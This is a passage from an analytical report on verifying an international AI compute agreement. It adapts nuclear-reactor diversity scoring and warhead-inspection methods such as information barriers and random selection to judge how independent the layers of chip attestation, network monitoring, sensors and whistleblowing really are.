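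Signal diversity probably deserves the most weight, since observing a different quantity is likely to change which violations are hard to detect. By this measure, the whistleblower and interview layers are nearly one layer. Both rely on what staff are willing and able to reveal. Baker and colleagues also suggest that verifiers could use interviews to let potential whistleblowers check their employer's declarations. The layers do differ usefully in that an interviewee may reveal a violation unintentionally.

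Diversity in the manufacturer and life-cycle attributes conflicts with the need for mutual trust. To reassure each side that the other's taps are not spying devices, Baker and colleagues propose that all parties use the same simple, open designs, perhaps developed jointly. Any flaw in the design would then be in every tap in every country. Harack and colleagues raise the possibility of installing independently designed systems side by side, one from each party and one from a credible third party, with an automatic alarm if their records disagree. That would add diversity, but each side would have three designs to worry about instead of one.

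There may also be too few experts to test the layers separately. One academic whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students, and that perhaps a handful of groups do very good work on attacking hardware. The same people could test the chips, the taps and the trusted cluster, and miss the same kind of flaw in each.

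AI auditors would help with the shortage because they could examine confidential evidence and then have their memories wiped. But if one model audits the evidence from all three technical layers, its blind spots become a common cause of failure. Using different models would help only partly, because Kim and colleagues found that different models often choose the same wrong answer.

### Where the translation breaks down

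A reactor trip system has a fixed, physical job, so two trip systems that are diverse this year will still be doing that job in ten years. But the rules of an AI agreement are likely to change. As chips and algorithms improve, a given capability needs less computing, so negotiators may have to revise the threshold for what counts as large-scale.

The value of a layer depends on the rule being verified. If the rule only caps how many chips a country may own, the verifier can skip the first three goals and look only for hidden clusters, so power meters in known data centres add almost nothing. If the rule bans certain training data, meters can help to reveal undeclared work, but they cannot show what the data contained. A grade for two layers therefore applies to only one rule, and an assessor would have to grade them again whenever the rule changed.

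The reactor attributes can also be hard to apply to people. NUREG/CR-7007 counts different runtime environments, meaning the supporting software in which a program runs, as a form of logic diversity. A whistleblower has no runtime environment, so an assessor could either treat the criterion as irrelevant or give full credit because a person and a computer differ as much as any two systems can. The second choice would make almost any pairing of a person with a machine look excellent.

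It could also be badly wrong. Suppose an engineer knows how her company uses its chips only from an internal dashboard, and managers have falsified both the dashboard and the declaration. She honestly tells the verifier that the two agree. Her testimony and the declaration look like separate evidence, but both repeat what the managers falsified. When the evidence comes from people, it is therefore useful to ask how they know what they report.

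The reactor attributes also assume that each system can do its job alone. The sensor layer cannot, because the verifier has to match the computing it measures with work it has confirmed. A cheat who found a way to fake the rerun samples could declare harmless work that never took place and use it to account for the chip-hours spent on a forbidden model. The verifier would then draw the wrong conclusion from accurate power readings. Applying Preckshot's rule that diversity earns no credit without independence would expose this dependence, but listing the differences between a power meter and a computer would not.

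Finally, all six layers may use the same definition of a violation. Suppose an agreement bans models that score above a certain level on a test of weapons knowledge, but the test doesn't cover an important skill. A dangerous model could then pass every check without any layer malfunctioning. The chips would correctly certify the test result, the trusted cluster would reproduce it, and the staff would truthfully say that the model passed.

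Baker and colleagues treat writing good rules as a separate, unsolved problem, and suggest that off-chip evaluations could use different test data from on-chip ones. Different data would help if one set of questions were faulty, but not if the rule itself left out the dangerous skill. Reactor designers face a similar problem when two systems share mistaken requirements, but they have a settled physical definition of shutdown.

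### Failing one component at a time

Preckshot's block method suits AI verification better than a list of differences, because it starts from what the layers share. An assessor would first divide the layers into blocks whose failures do not spread to other blocks. The AI chips, the taps, the sensors and the trusted cluster are natural candidates.

Assessors also need to check the connections between blocks. Baker and colleagues suggest that a tap might also send data into a cluster to test what is in its memory. This would give the verifier more information, but it would turn a one-way link into a two-way one, and an assessor might then have to treat the tap and the cluster as a single block.

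Staff who answer to the same managers and face the same threats may all stay silent for the same reason, so the whistleblower and interview layers belong in one block unless they rely on different people.

The assessor then assumes that one component fails everywhere in a way that makes every violation look compliant, and checks how that failure would affect each of the four goals.

The descriptions in the proposal are detailed enough for a rough version:

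| What fails everywhere | Goals affected | Layers lost | Layers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure boot on the AI chips | All four | Chip security | The other five, if the trusted cluster uses different chips |
| The trusted cluster | 1, 2 and 3 | Taps and sensors | Chip security, if it does its own analysis, and the three people-based layers |
| The method for rerunning work | 1 and 3 | Sensors | The other five, or four if the taps are only between servers |
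| The inventory of older chips | 4 | Chip security, taps and sensors | The three people-based layers |
| Staff willingness to talk | All four | Whistleblowers and interviews | The three technical layers, and intelligence without inside sources |
| The definition of a violation | 2, or all four if the size threshold is wrong | All six | None |

The first row shows how one purchasing decision can change the result. The verifier may want the trusted cluster to use the same chips as the inspected party, because that makes exact reruns easier. A fault in those chips could then disable chip security and corrupt the analysis of both taps and sensors, leaving only the people-based layers. Baker and colleagues suggest partial remedies, such as having the inspected party convert its code to run on the verifier's hardware, or comparing results across several kinds of chip.

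The third row affects two goals because all three accounting methods in the proposal start from declared work that the verifier has already confirmed, so an error in that confirmation carries over into the accounting. Taps between servers might not compensate for such an error, since the proposal presents them more as a supplement to rerunning work than as a separate guarantee.

Preckshot required at least two of a reactor's four echelons to remain unimpaired by faults in their interconnections. Every row except the last seems to meet a similar standard, but counting layers treats them all as equally strong. The row for older chips shows why that is misleading.

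Suppose a government bought thousands of AI chips before the agreement and left them out of its inventory. All three technical layers miss the site for that same reason. The chips have no feature that makes them refuse unapproved work, nobody has installed taps or sensors near them, and the tracking system has no record of them. Among the other layers, whistleblowers and interviews form a single block, and people who work at a hidden site will not be on the interview list. The verifier is left mostly with intelligence and whatever outsiders report.

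Baker and colleagues reasonably argue that a hidden data centre needs builders, maintenance crews, and suppliers of power and equipment, any of whom might talk, and that satellite images could reveal suspicious sites. Someone who built underwater to avoid the satellites would have to hire one of the few companies with experience of such work, and its staff might report the project. These sources are useful because they do not depend on the AI chips or on the laboratory's own staff.

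The block method considers one shared failure at a time, on the assumption that two unrelated failures are unlikely to happen together. But a state that plans to cheat can cause two at once by putting unrecorded chips in a building that few people know about and choosing those people for their loyalty. That would combine the failures in the fourth and fifth rows of the table and leave only intelligence gathered without inside sources. Other countries would then have to rely on the few governments with strong intelligence services, whose findings they could not easily check.

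## Three pairs of AI checks scored on the worksheet

The 2010 worksheet compares two systems at a time, so an assessor has to grade the six layers in pairs. The three pairs scored here are illustrations. Nobody has submitted such a pair for grading, and another assessor could reasonably tick different boxes.

The worksheet has 25 criteria under the seven attributes. Each criterion a pair meets adds 100 × the attribute's weight × the criterion's weight within that attribute. Signal diversity has a weight of 0.867 and its strongest criterion has a weight of 0.5, so two systems that measure different quantities by different physical effects score 100 × 0.867 × 0.5, or about 43 points. The normalised score is the total divided by 271, and a pair passes if it reaches 1.0.

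Ticking either "different technologies" or "different approaches within a technology" automatically adds 12 other credits, worth 193 points, on the grounds that such systems usually differ in maker, circuitry and programs too. The tick for different approaches is worth 33 points itself, so it adds 226 points in total, or 83% of the pass mark. Some of the other ticks also add credits automatically, but fewer.

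In the table, T marks a difference the assessor ticks and A marks an automatic credit. The table omits criteria that no pair meets.

| Attribute | Difference | Points | Attestation and network monitor | Attestation from two chip makers | Attestation and whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Technologies | 50.0 | – | – | T |
| Design | Approaches within one technology | 33.3 | T | – | – |
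| Design | Architectures | 16.7 | A | T | A |
| Equipment manufacturer | Makers, with fundamentally different designs | 10.0 | A | T | A |
| Logic processing equipment | Processor architectures | 25.8 | A | A | A |
| Logic processing equipment | Arrangement of components, such as circuit boards | 12.9 | A | A | A |
| Logic processing equipment | Data paths | 6.4 | A | A | A |
| Function | Underlying mechanisms | 30.0 | – | – | T |
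| Function | Purpose, function, control logic or means of actuation | 20.0 | T | – | – |
| Life-cycle | Design companies | 27.3 | A | T | A |
| Life-cycle | Designers, engineers or programmers | 13.7 | A | A | A |
| Life-cycle | Testers, installers or certifiers | 6.8 | A | A | A |
| Signal | Quantities, sensed by different physical effects | 43.4 | T | – | T |
| Signal | Sensors only, for the same quantity | 14.5 | – | T | – |
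| Logic | Algorithms and program architecture | 29.3 | A | T | A |
| Logic | Timing or order of execution | 22.0 | A | – | A |
| Logic | Runtime environments | 14.7 | A | T | A |
| Logic | Programming languages | 7.3 | A | – | A |
| **Total** | | | **290** | **178** | **316** |
| **Normalised score** | | | **1.07** | **0.66** | **1.17** |

Misprints in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2010 report could change a close result. Its appendix gives the divisor as 286 in one place and 259 in another, and one spreadsheet formula gives different designers the larger weight meant for different companies. The totals here use a divisor of 271 and the listed weights.

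### Attestation and a network monitor

The network monitor is a tap on the traffic between servers. The assessor ticks three differences between it and attestation: they take different approaches within digital technology, observe different quantities and have different purposes. These ticks earn 97 points and the automatic credits add 193, so the pair passes with 290 points (1.07).

Two-thirds of that total comes from differences that nobody has checked. Suppose an inspector finds that one company designed and made both devices, and that their programs use the same runtime environment and programming language. Striking those four credits leaves 230 points (0.85). The pair can fail on fewer discoveries than that:

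| Credits struck | Total | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 290 | 1.07 |
| Manufacturer | 280 | 1.03 |
| Runtime and programming language | 268 | 0.99 |
| Design company | 262 | 0.97 |
| Manufacturer and design company | 252 | 0.93 |
| All four | 230 | 0.85 |

The verdict therefore depends on facts about suppliers that outsiders can't easily see. A contractor could change one of these facts between grading and installation by moving the design work to a cheaper firm.

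The 2010 report allows two systems to come from one manufacturer if separate teams develop them. The worksheet gives 7.5 points for fundamentally different designs from the same manufacturer and 20.5 for separate management teams. Adding both to the 230 points brings the total to 258 (0.95), which still fails. The technology tick also triggers credits for different designers and testers, and these remain in the spreadsheet after the assessor strikes the credit for different companies. If the same engineers worked on both devices, the assessor has to strike these credits by hand, which lowers the 230 points to 210 (0.77).

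Two of the three ticks are also open to dispute. The 2010 report's example of different approaches is a general-purpose processor paired with a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. If the monitor and the chip's attestation system both run on ordinary processors, the assessor can claim only different architectures. The pair would then total 256 (0.95), even if the assessor had evidence for every other difference in the column.

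The signal tick is doubtful because a chip's internal state and its network traffic are different quantities, but electronics reads both as digital data. If the assessor decides that both are measured through the same physical effect, the total falls to 275 (1.01), which is 4 points above the pass mark. Every automatic credit is worth more than that, so removing any one of them would fail the pair.

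The 2010 report also tells users to justify each difference by the failures they worry about. If they worry that a government has corrupted a firmware supplier that serves both devices, the points for observing different quantities are irrelevant, because the corrupted firmware could falsify both records.

### Attestation from two chip makers

Suppose a developer runs the same safety test on AI chips from two makers, and each chip signs a record of the result. The assessor ticks the boxes for different architectures, makers, design companies, algorithms and runtime environments. Both chips report the same quantity, so the pair gets only the lowest signal credit. The pair has no functional diversity because both chips do the same job in the same way. Its total score is 178 (0.66).

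The 2010 report recommends a combination of differences for reactor systems that use different processors within one technology. With the published weights, this combination scores about 266 points (0.98), slightly below the report's pass mark. Function and signal account for 107 of those points, compared with 14 for the two chips. A reactor designer can have one computer measure pressure and the other measure neutron flux, but two attestation systems report much the same thing.

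The assessor could add different timing, different programming languages, a second quantity and a different purpose. These additions would bring the total almost exactly to the pass mark, but one of the systems would then be doing more than attestation.

The low score looks reasonable. Security researchers reported in 2025 that secure hardware from Intel and AMD shared a weakness. Baker and colleagues give reasons to expect shared weaknesses across the industry. Makers have an incentive to put speed and early release ahead of security, rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products, and often don't reserve a separate part of the chip for security. Different companies can make the same compromises because they face the same market.

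However, the pair would score 0.66 whether or not its chips shared a known weakness, because no criterion covers known flaws.

### Attestation and a whistleblower programme

A certificate signed by a chip and a report from a worried engineer have very little in common, and this pair scores the highest of the three. The assessor ticks different technologies, different underlying mechanisms and different signals, and the automatic credits bring the total to 316 (1.17).

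But 128 of those points come from the two equipment attributes and the logic attribute. The whistleblower programme gets them for having a different processor, different data paths and a different programming language from the chip. If the assessor removes these criteria because they have no meaning for people, 188 points remain (0.69). The most dissimilar pair then fails, with only 10 points more than the pair made up of two brands of AI chip.

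A better programme could not raise the score to 271 points. Without the equipment and logic attributes, a pair run by different organisations can earn at most 261, even if it meets every remaining criterion that doesn't contradict another. The worksheet gives zero both when two systems are alike and when a criterion doesn't apply, so the 0.69 is not evidence that chips and whistleblowers fail together.

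The score of 1.17 is no better as evidence that the two checks fail separately, because it would be the same whether the programme was open to thousands of staff or had only six loyal managers as potential informants.

### Scoring only the criteria that apply

One repair is to divide the points a pair earns by the points available to it. On the full worksheet, a pair that avoids contradictory ticks can earn at most 390 points, so the average of 271 is 70% of the maximum. Attestation and whistleblowers earn 188 of their 261 available points, or 72%. Dividing 72% by 70% gives a score of 1.03, which narrowly passes.

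This repair takes little effort but is easy to abuse. If the assessor also rules out the two weaker signal criteria, arguing that a person is not a sensor, the points available fall to 218 and the score rises to 1.24, although the checks have not changed. The parties would have to agree on which criteria apply before anyone scored a pair.

The comparison is also uneven because the 70% average comes from 15 strategies scored on all seven attributes. Those strategies might have averaged higher or lower if scored on only four.

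### Requiring evidence for automatic credits

Under the 2010 report, designers are expected to make sure that automatic credits are real, and reviewers are supposed to confirm them. According to the report, the credits may be undeserved if, for example, a programmable chip merely imitates an ordinary processor, or if the two systems share parts or staff. But the spreadsheet includes each automatic credit unless the user removes it by typing a character other than X in the column for intentional differences.

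A stricter version would start every automatic credit at zero and add it only after an auditor had seen evidence for it. Attestation and the network monitor would then start with 97 points (0.36). The pair would pass only with evidence for 174 of the 193 automatic points, or about 90%.

This repair directly addresses the weakness in that pair's score and is probably the most valuable of the four. But it is slow and intrusive, because suppliers would have to open their designs, contracts and staff records to outsiders. Two devices that really differ could still fail because a small supplier kept poor records. A government that disliked a particular layer could lower its score by refusing access.

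### Disqualifying some shared dependencies

Because the worksheet adds up points, differences elsewhere can offset a dangerous connection between two checks. An assessor could instead refuse to score a pair until its designers remove certain connections. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2024 guidance provides a model, since its conditions for diversity inside one system rule out certain shared resources and engineering tools.

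Attestation and the network monitor might both depend on the trusted cluster. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could use this cluster to check the chips' certificates, and could also use trusted chips to analyse the network traffic. If both analyses ran on one cluster, anyone who corrupted it could get a violation past both checks.

The compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, is easier to overlook. Inspectors can analyse the traffic by working out from the declared code what the chips should send one another, which may require a compiler that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues also list a secure compiler among the ways to confirm that the software on a chip matches its disclosed design. If both checks used the same corrupted compiler, the certificates and the traffic analysis could agree and both be wrong.

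A workable rule would disqualify a pair only if the failure of a shared part could make a violation look compliant. A shared power supply would be acceptable, because if a power cut stops both the certificates and the monitor's records, the verifier notices the gap and can ask about it. But if both devices sign their records with the same secret key, a thief who steals it can forge two records that agree. The 2010 report similarly accepts shared parts that are simple enough to test thoroughly.

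The main drawback is that the verifier might need two trusted clusters, two compilers and two sets of keys, and would have to secure them all. An overly strict rule could also leave no pairs to score, since any two technical checks are likely to share something.

Under the 2024 guidance, reviewers assess connected systems by the standard that applies to the most important one, so even an office server that delivered updates to both devices would get the same scrutiny as the devices.

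### Choosing new weights

The published weights come from practice and advice on reactors, trains and chemical plants. Replacing them with weights for AI is an obvious repair but the hardest to justify, because the reactor weights are at least based on a survey. For most attributes, the weight is the number of times the 15 surveyed strategies used its criteria, divided by the number of possible uses. The three signal criteria had 45 possible uses and the survey counted 39, which gives a weight of 0.867. The four manufacturer criteria had 60 possible uses and the survey counted 15, which gives 0.25.

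The 2010 report assumes that when engineers often use a kind of diversity, they do so because it works. That is debatable even for reactors, since engineers may also choose what is cheap or what a regulator already accepts. For AI verification, nobody can count how often each kind is used, because most of the technical layers do not exist yet. Experts could suggest weights quickly, but those weights would be opinions about untested systems. Building several pairs of checks, attacking them and counting how often both checks in a pair fail together would give much better weights, but it would take years and require the systems that the score is supposed to help choose.

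New weights would also need a new pass mark. The experiments on joint failure suggest giving more weight to signal diversity. If an assessor doubled that weight, the AI pair of attestation and the monitor would rise from 290 points to 333, but the reactor combination with different processors would rise from 266 to 353 because it uses all three signal criteria. The AI pair would fall behind even though neither design had changed. Governments would have good reason to argue for weights that favoured their preferred layers, and no survey could settle the argument.

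### What an auditor would need to see

Someone has to check the ticks on the worksheet, whichever repairs the parties adopt. The 2024 guidance calls for reactor applicants to document shared resources, connections to other systems and the basis for each claim, and an AI auditor would need at least as much documentation. The list below covers every difference ticked or credited in the three pairs.

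| Claimed difference | Documents | Access and tests |
|---|---|---|
| Technology, approach or architecture | Design specifications, including any part that imitates another kind of processor | Open sample devices and compare them with the specifications |
| Manufacturer | Parts lists traced back to the chip foundry, and lists of circuit designs licensed from others | Visit factories and take apart a random sample |
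| Processor architecture | Instruction manuals and published lists of known flaws | Try the flaws found in one processor on the other |
| Arrangement of components and data paths | Board layouts and lists of supporting chips | Trace the connections and look for undeclared links |
| Mechanism or purpose | An account of which violations each check should catch, and how | Stage the same mock violation against both checks |
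| Design company | Contracts, subcontracts and ownership records, including joint ventures | Question managers at both companies |
| Designers and testers | Staff lists, approval records for design changes, and a record of the AI models used | Interview engineers separately and examine the history of the code |
| Quantity measured, or separate sensors | Sensor specifications and calibration records | Give one system a false reading and see whether the other is affected |
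| Algorithms | Source code, design notes and lists of shared software libraries | Run both programs on the same difficult cases and count joint failures |
| Timing or order of execution | Timing specifications and logs | Record both systems while they work |
| Runtime environment | Every operating system, firmware version and software tool in use | Compare the software actually loaded with trusted reference copies |
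| Programming language | Source code and compiler records | Rebuild the programs and compare them with the installed versions |

Some of this evidence is ordinary paperwork. A hardware specialist told Baker and colleagues that changing an existing chip design normally leaves records of several layers of approval. Those records could show whether the same engineers approved both devices. Makers also publish lists of known flaws in their processors, and the 2010 report suggests comparing these lists to judge how different two processors are.

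Taking chips apart is much harder. Baker and colleagues describe removing a chip's layers one at a time and scanning each with an electron microscope. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers. Laboratories could work faster by using a separate copy of the chip for each layer, but that would destroy more chips and need more equipment. A perfect match between the scans and the disclosed design shows only that the factory followed that design. The auditor still has to compare the two designs for shared circuits and mistakes.

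Smaller programs are also easier to audit. The Linux operating system has millions of lines of code, but some hypervisors, the programs that keep virtual machines separate, have only tens of thousands. An agreement could require small programs for verification work so that auditors could realistically read them. The auditor would also need reference copies from a trustworthy source. Baker and colleagues suggest that, if the chip's designer is untrusted, the verifier and the inspected party create the reference values together by simulating a correct start-up.

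Suppliers will want to keep their designs secret. Confidential computing could in principle let an auditor compare two designs without taking copies, but as Baker and colleagues point out, it is secure only on equipment that the verifier has other reasons to trust. An auditor who used it to examine the same kind of secure hardware would be assuming part of what the audit was meant to establish.

For a whistleblower programme, the auditor would instead ask for its rules, how many staff can use it, what protection and rewards it offers, and who controls it. Former employees could say whether staff knew enough to recognise a violation and how they knew it. The auditor could also submit test reports to see whether they reach the verifier. To protect informants, the programme should give the auditor totals rather than informants' names.

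The evidence would also go out of date. A firmware update could give two devices the same runtime environment, and a merger could turn two design companies into one. The auditor would therefore need notice of such changes and the right to remove a credit between full audits.

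## Warhead inspection equipment and independence against a cheating party

An auditor could confirm every difference on the worksheet and still not know whether a government had tampered with both devices. Branch Technical Position 7-19 covers only hidden design defects, not tampering.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission deals with cybersecurity in separate guidance. If an applicant describes security features, the staff check only that these features do not make the safety system less reliable or stop it from doing its job, not whether they would keep an attacker out. This division is reasonable for a reactor, because the owner wants the safety system to work, but a government under inspection may want the checks to fail, and it owns the building where they take place.

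### How intent changes the odds

The models of joint failure average over easy and hard violations, giving E[θ_A θ_B], where θ_A(*x*) and θ_B(*x*) are two monitors' chances of missing violation *x*. A cheat who knows both monitors doesn't choose at random. The relevant figure is then the largest value of the product:

P(both miss) = max over *x* of θ_A(*x*) × θ_B(*x*)

In the earlier example, two monitors look for undeclared training runs. Each monitor finds 10% of runs hard to detect. It misses half of those and 1% of the rest.

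| Share of the first monitor's hard runs that are also hard for the second | Both miss a random run | Both miss the run a cheat would choose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0011 | 0.005 |
| 10% | 0.0035 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.0131 | 0.25 |
| All | 0.0251 | 0.25 |

In the 10% row, the monitors' misses look statistically independent, but a cheating party that finds the overlap gets past both monitors one time in four, about 70 times the average rate. Shrinking the overlap does not help against this party unless the overlap is eliminated, because the party needs only one usable case.

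The formula is pessimistic because it assumes that the cheat knows everything about both monitors and can use any run. Some hard-to-detect runs may be too slow or expensive to be worth using. If the cheat knows only which runs the first monitor finds hard and picks one of them at random, the chance of evading both monitors in the 10% row is about 0.03. Keeping a monitor's details secret therefore helps somewhat, but the inspected party will usually insist on examining the equipment before letting it in.

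*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes a related problem. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and an attacker sees the list. He avoids the top two because the defenders may be ready for them, and the bottom two because they seem unlikely to work. He therefore chooses the third, which makes the ranking wrong. Keeping the list secret does not solve the problem, since an attacker can also research the options before choosing. Brown and Cox recommend preparing for the worst of a plausible range of probabilities instead of relying on one best estimate.

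They also show that a better-informed attacker is sometimes less dangerous. In one of their examples, an attacker can find out in advance whether either of two plans would work. In 28% of cases neither would, so the attacker gives up. This is a reason to let governments see that the checks on an AI agreement are strong, even if that means less secrecy.

Probability is still useful when the failure is deliberate. Littlewood and Strigini (2004) point out in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* that an attacker acts on purpose but is unsure about the system, and the system's owner is unsure what attackers will do. The owner can express that uncertainty as a degree of belief. Littlewood and Strigini concede that statistical extrapolation is close to impossible for one-off attacks by hostile governments. A verifier could therefore estimate the probability that a rival would defeat two layers,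 but would have almost no record to check the estimate against.

### Devices that two rivals must trust

Arms-control engineers have spent decades working on equipment that one side has a motive to corrupt. Treaties between Washington and Moscow provided for the verified destruction of missiles and bombers, but not of warheads. No state has yet tried, under an arms-control agreement, to confirm that another has dismantled its nuclear weapons, according to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026).

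Warheads give off radiation that can identify them, but a detailed measurement would also reveal design secrets. Engineers have therefore tried to build information barriers, devices that take the measurement, keep the data inside and display only a pass or a fail.

Both sides have to trust such a device. Certification assures the host, which owns the warhead, that the device will not leak secrets, and authentication assures the inspector that the displayed result is true. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) explain in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* that either process is fairly easy alone, but doing both is hard because each side wants to be the last to examine the device in private.

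In Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), the physicist Alexander Glaser points out that a party that owns the weapon, controls the room and builds the inspection machine can design one "that always gives you a green light".

New START, which limited American and Russian deployed warheads until it expired in February 2026, gave the host country a great deal of access to inspectors' equipment. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules. Inspectors who brought their own equipment had to send it 30 days ahead. The host could partly disassemble it during an eight-hour examination, with the inspector present, and stored it between uses in a facility the host controlled. The inspectors' own checks mostly established that the neutron detectors responded to a test source. These limited checks suited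 the task, since inspectors mainly used the detectors to confirm that an object was not nuclear. Confirming that an object is a real warhead would need much stronger authentication, which Vavrek and colleagues call an open problem.

### Joint design and random selection

MacArthur and colleagues propose a procedure that gives both sides confidence in the same device:

1. The two sides develop the device together.
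2. The host certifies several copies.
3. The inspector picks one copy at random for the inspection and at least one more to take home. The rest become spares under joint seal.
4. The inspector examines the take-home copy in its own laboratory, using any test it likes.
5. Both sides test the copy chosen for the inspection.
6. They use it on the warhead.

The host never loses control of a device that will go near its warhead, and the inspector can take apart an identical one. The procedure depends on unbroken custody, so the host must watch the inspection copy from certification until use, and the inspector must watch both chosen copies from selection onward.

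Random selection can also protect the host. Kowitt and colleagues describe a version in which the inspector supplies *n* copies, the host takes apart all but two, and the parties use the remaining pair. If the inspector has altered two copies, the chance that both survive is

p = 2 / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

With ten copies this is about 2%. A single altered copy would survive with probability 2/*n*, or 20%, so the number of copies needed depends on whether one altered device could do harm alone.

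The method requires copies of the same design, the opposite of diversity, because otherwise an inspector who examined one copy would learn nothing about the others. If the design has a flaw that neither side has noticed, every copy has it, and random selection offers no protection. A second device of a different design could help, but the parties would then need several copies of each.

MacArthur and colleagues also assume that both sides are committed to the agreement. This makes joint design easier to imagine, but it excludes the kind of government an AI verifier should worry about most, one that wants to cheat. Random selection is still useful against such a government, because it cannot know which copy the inspector will take home.

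### What Britain and Norway found

The United Kingdom and Norway have worked together on warhead verification since 2007. Their paper *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes a 2010 exercise at a British nuclear weapons establishment. British staff played the host under an imaginary treaty, and Norwegians played the inspectors, who had to plan how to seal containers and use a radiation detector.

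For security reasons, the hosts withheld the building plans and would not discuss how the containers were made. The inspectors could not tell how well the seals or the detector would work, or whether the hosts could fake a reading. They left without a suitable inspection strategy, and a perfect detector would not have given them one, because their doubts were about the building and the containers.

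The two countries also designed an information barrier together. It checks whether a plutonium sample is weapons-grade by testing whether the ratio of two isotopes is above an agreed threshold. In 2012 the team tried it on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, with European inspectors present. They then improved the analysis and tested it on standard samples in 2014.

The software was written once in the high-level language Ada and once in assembly language, to learn which version would be easier to authenticate. The reactor worksheet would give the two programs points for using different languages. But both perform the same mathematical analysis, so an error in the mathematics would affect both.

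Norway and the United Kingdom call the device a research tool and expect it would be difficult to use in the field. They recommend designing equipment jointly from the first specification and planning its security through deployment, use and retrieval. They also distinguish trust from confidence, because two states may trust each other very little and still be confident that they would detect cheating.

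### Old chips and simple circuits

Modern electronics are hard to authenticate because a processor may contain billions of transistors, any of which could be part of a hidden function. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, built an information barrier based on an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, mapped its whole circuit and built working replicas.

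Kütt and Glaser give two reasons to trust the 1970s chip. First, it is so simple that it has little room for hidden functions. Second, it is implausible that anyone in the 1970s planted a flaw for use against a kind of inspection device that nobody had yet specified. No criterion on the reactor worksheet covers the second reason, which concerns who had a motive to corrupt the chip, and when.

The device records gamma rays from a reference object and compares them with those from the object under inspection. In the tests, the reference was a cobalt source and the "wrong" object was the same source with a little caesium added. A measurement takes two to three minutes. After 150 measurements of each object, the results fell into two clearly separate groups.

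These were weak laboratory sources, not warheads, and the machine also needed two custom-built circuit cards. Factories still make the 6502, so an inspector would have to show that a particular chip was old or compare its circuit with the known design.

Kowitt and colleagues built a device without a computer. It consists of about 500 separate parts, such as resistors and transistors, that an inspector can X-ray or test one by one. The raw detector signal passes through only 15 of them. The device sends neutrons through an object and counts those that arrive during two agreed time windows. The ratio of the two counts was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, a difference of six standard deviations.

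The experiment used simple plates of uranium, and the researchers have not yet tested the device against objects with a misleading shape. They also have not settled how to establish where the parts came from or how to authenticate the detector, its power supply and the cables.

AI verifiers could use this approach for power meters and perhaps for simple network devices, but not for AI chips, which have to be complex to do their work. Simple hardware is also inflexible. Changing what the analogue device measures requires physically adjusting its circuits, and the rules of an AI agreement may need frequent revision.

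### Tracing access to both devices

Warhead inspectors want to know who could have altered a device, who has held it and who chose the unit for testing. The diversity worksheet has no place for the answers. Consider the pair of chip attestation and a network monitor, which scored 1.07, and suppose it has this history:

| Stage | Chip that signs certificates | Network monitor | Who could alter both |
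|---|---|---|---|
| Design | A chip company | A team from both countries | Nobody |
| Manufacture | A leading foundry | An older factory that both sides supervise | Nobody |
| Storage and installation | The inspected party | The inspected party | The inspected party |
| Software updates | Sent through the data centre's server | Sent through the same server | Whoever runs the server |

Most of the worksheet credits come from the first two rows, where everything is separate. In the other rows, one party has access to both devices. If the verifier stored the monitors itself and updated them by hand, the pair would be much safer but would still score 1.07.

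Seals and cameras can limit what the inspected party does with a device in storage. Vavrek and colleagues suggest an additional test. Before handing over a device, the inspector runs it with a secret series of random settings and records the results. After getting it back, the inspector repeats the series and looks for differences. On a gamma-ray detector, the method revealed both kinds of tampering that the team tried. Because the method compares the device with its earlier behaviour, it cannot reveal tampering from before the first run.

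The choice of unit matters as much as the test. If the inspected party selects the chips that an auditor will examine, a clean result shows little about the others. If the verifier draws them by lot, it can calculate the chance of missing the altered ones. When a fraction *f* of the chips in a large cluster has been altered, a random sample of *k* chips contains none of them with probability

(1 − *f*)^*k*

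If 1% of a cluster's chips are altered, a random sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of including none of them, whether the cluster has 10,000 chips or a million. Random selection is therefore easier to apply to AI chips than to treaty instruments, which exist in small numbers. Sandia Lab News reported that American engineers made fewer than 24 sets for New START. But at $30,000 a chip, destroying 300 would cost $9 million, and the calculation assumes that the laboratory detects any altered chip in the sample.

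### Combining evidence as nuclear inspectors do

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, uses many tools rather than relying on a single device. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) reviewed 24 tools that the agency uses to evaluate states and looked for an AI equivalent of each. The tools belong to three streams of information: what a state reports, what the agency collects through inspections and other fieldwork, and other material such as news, scientific papers and tips from other states. Analysts compare the streams, and Krawec credits this cross-checking with making the system work.

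She recommends a similar combination for AI, made up of open sources, voluntary disclosures, and third-party work such as inspections and compute monitoring. She discusses three tools in detail:

- A public database of news, research papers, leaks and shipping information about AI is highly feasible, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission.
- Voluntary reports by developers, covering matters such as compute use and outside audits, are moderately feasible.
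- Compulsory inventories of the hardware in each data centre have low feasibility, because they need an authority with the power to demand them.

These ratings describe how hard each tool would be to set up, not how often two tools would be wrong together. The easier tools also depend heavily on what developers choose to reveal. The database would collect company announcements, and voluntary reports also come from the companies. If both omit the same cluster, their agreement is not evidence that the cluster doesn't exist. Leaks and shipping records are better evidence because the developer has less control over them.

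Hardware inventories used alone have the same weakness, because the inspected party writes them. The IAEA compares the nuclear equivalent, an itemised list of the material at a site, with inspectors' own measurements. A verifier who adopts the three streams should therefore record who controlled the origin of each piece of evidence, and count two pieces from the same origin as one.

### Whether unlike systems still slow a cheat

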